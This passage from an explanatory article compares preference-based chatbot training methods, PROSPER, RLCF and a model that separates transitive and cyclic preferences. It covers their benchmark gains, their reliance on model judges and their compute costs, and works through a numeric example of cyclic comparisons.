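PROSPER lowered the chatbot's average over five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following from 72.6 to 71.7. It also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a chatbot repeats common misconceptions, from 68.42 to 65.97. RLCF had the same TruthfulQA score, and the two simplified versions scored slightly lower, so the loss probably comes from something all four methods share rather than from PROSPER's focus on the worst item.

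### Did handling cycles cause the gains?

The fixed-opponent version is the most informative comparison. On any one item, each reply's reward is a single number, its average win rate against the reference policy, so cycles on the item can't affect the order of the rewards. This version still achieved 5.2 of the 6.8 points gained on Arena-Hard and 14.1 of the 18.3 on AlpacaEval, about three quarters of each.

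At most a quarter of the improvement can therefore come from letting the opponent adapt, the part of PROSPER designed for cycles on a single item. Even that quarter may not come from handling cycles, because an adaptive opponent concentrates on replies that beat the chatbot, which could make training more useful even if the judge's verdicts never formed cycles. To test the role of cycles, one could compare the gains on training prompts with and without cyclic verdicts.

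Comparing the single-verdict version with PROSPER tests what separate checklist items add, and the results are mixed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the single-verdict version matches PROSPER on AlpacaEval and trails by 5 points on Arena-Hard. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scores 24.7 on AlpacaEval against PROSPER's 35.8, or 7.4 against 20.9 after adjusting for length. Separate items could help because they avoid the cycles that merging can create, or because a narrow question is easier to judge correctly.

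The experiments don't show that training on the worst item is better than training on all of them, because no version averaged the pairwise verdicts over the items. RLCF averages over items, but it also differs by judging replies one at a time. The single-verdict version beats RLCF by 14 points on AlpacaEval without using separate items, which suggests that pairwise judging accounts for much of the difference.

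All the main results also rely on model judges. Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-14B as a judge partly because it agreed with their own judgements, but they didn't ask people to compare the trained chatbots. They also used Arena-Hard to tune how many pairs to discard before training, so that benchmark is not an independent test. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows that changing the judge can change how the same systems rank. The chatbots have 3 and 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than the strongest current models, which may have less to gain from this kind of training.

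Rankings can also depend on the choice of baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by win rate against a baseline, using each chatbot as the baseline in turn. Only 20% kept the same place throughout. They recommend comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, replace the single ranking with a set of joint winners for each context, such as a type of task or a group of users. Their method estimates a version of the von Neumann winner over the available models and counts every model with a positive probability as a joint winner.

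### The cost of training on the worst item

For each prompt, PROSPER puts all the weight on the weakest item, however unimportant it is. A chatbot that does well on safe dosage and badly on friendly tone trains on tone alone, whereas RLCF's weights can reflect that safe dosage matters more. PROSPER would also count a change as a loss if it greatly improved four items but slightly worsened the weakest one.

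The checklists come from a language model, so some items will be badly chosen. If an item requires something the chatbot can't do, it may remain the worst item throughout training and keep the others from having any influence. Noise adds to the problem, because the program estimates the chatbot's win rates from two of its replies and two from the reference policy. The item with the lowest estimate may simply have had the unluckiest sample, which is more likely when the checklist is long.

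Separate verdicts also take a lot of computing time. In each round, judging took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, while writing the replies took 2 hours on the same processors and training the chatbot took 3 hours on 8 processors. Judging therefore used more than 90% of the computing time, although the update for each prompt uses the verdicts on only one item.

### Learning the cyclic part separately

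Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, start from overall comparisons, without a checklist. Their preference model splits each comparison into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let s(x, y) be the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers x to y. The model sets

s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + c(x, y),

where r is an ordinary reward and c is the cyclic part. The split is unique if c averages to zero for every reply. For a finite list of replies, r(x) is then the average of s(x, y) over all replies y, including x itself.

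For example, suppose the painkiller replies form a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, with the last win much clearer than the other two. The average scores are r(A) = 1, r(B) = 0 and r(C) = −1.

| Pair | s | Difference in r | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C over B | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| A over C | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A reward model that includes the last column predicts all three comparisons correctly, but without that column it would wrongly predict that A beats B and B beats C.

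To calculate c, the model gives each reply a position on a circle. A reply gets a positive c against another if it is less than half a turn ahead, so three evenly spaced replies form a cycle. An earlier model by other researchers used such positions without a separate reward. With a single circle, that model can't represent a fourth reply that beats all three, because all three would have to lie in the half-circle behind it. Huang and colleagues' model can represent the fourth reply by giving it a high r, and it can also use more circles. With one circle, it needs only three numbers per reply, so it doesn't have to process every pair of replies together.

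They then train a chatbot against this model in rounds. In round t, the transitive part has weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part has weight 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round and only 42% of its full weight in the third, the last round in the main comparison.

RewardBench 2 tests whether a preference model picks the best of several replies. The best models without the split averaged 56.4% accuracy at 2 billion parameters and 70.1% at 8 billion, and the split raised these figures to 57.6% and 71.0%. These gains are small, and in some tests removing a component of the new model raised accuracy by up to 0.6 points. A chatbot trained with the smaller model and the changing weights scored 46.8% on an earlier edition of Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry model. Keeping the weights fixed at their full values gave a smaller improvement,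 so the chatbot did better when the cyclic part counted for less.

The split is also less clean in practice than in theory. The cyclic part averages to zero only if the replies' positions average to the centre of the circle. In one trained model, the average position was about (0.13, −0.51) on a circle of radius 1, so the "cyclic" part probably also contained some ordinary ranking.

Even if the model cleanly separated the cyclic part of a judge's overall preferences from the rest, it wouldn't show whether the cycles came from inconsistent judgments or from combining several criteria. A developer with a checklist could fit the model to each item separately and again to the overall verdicts. Any cyclic part within an item would have to come from inconsistency on that item. A much larger cyclic part in the overall verdicts would suggest that combining the criteria produced cycles.
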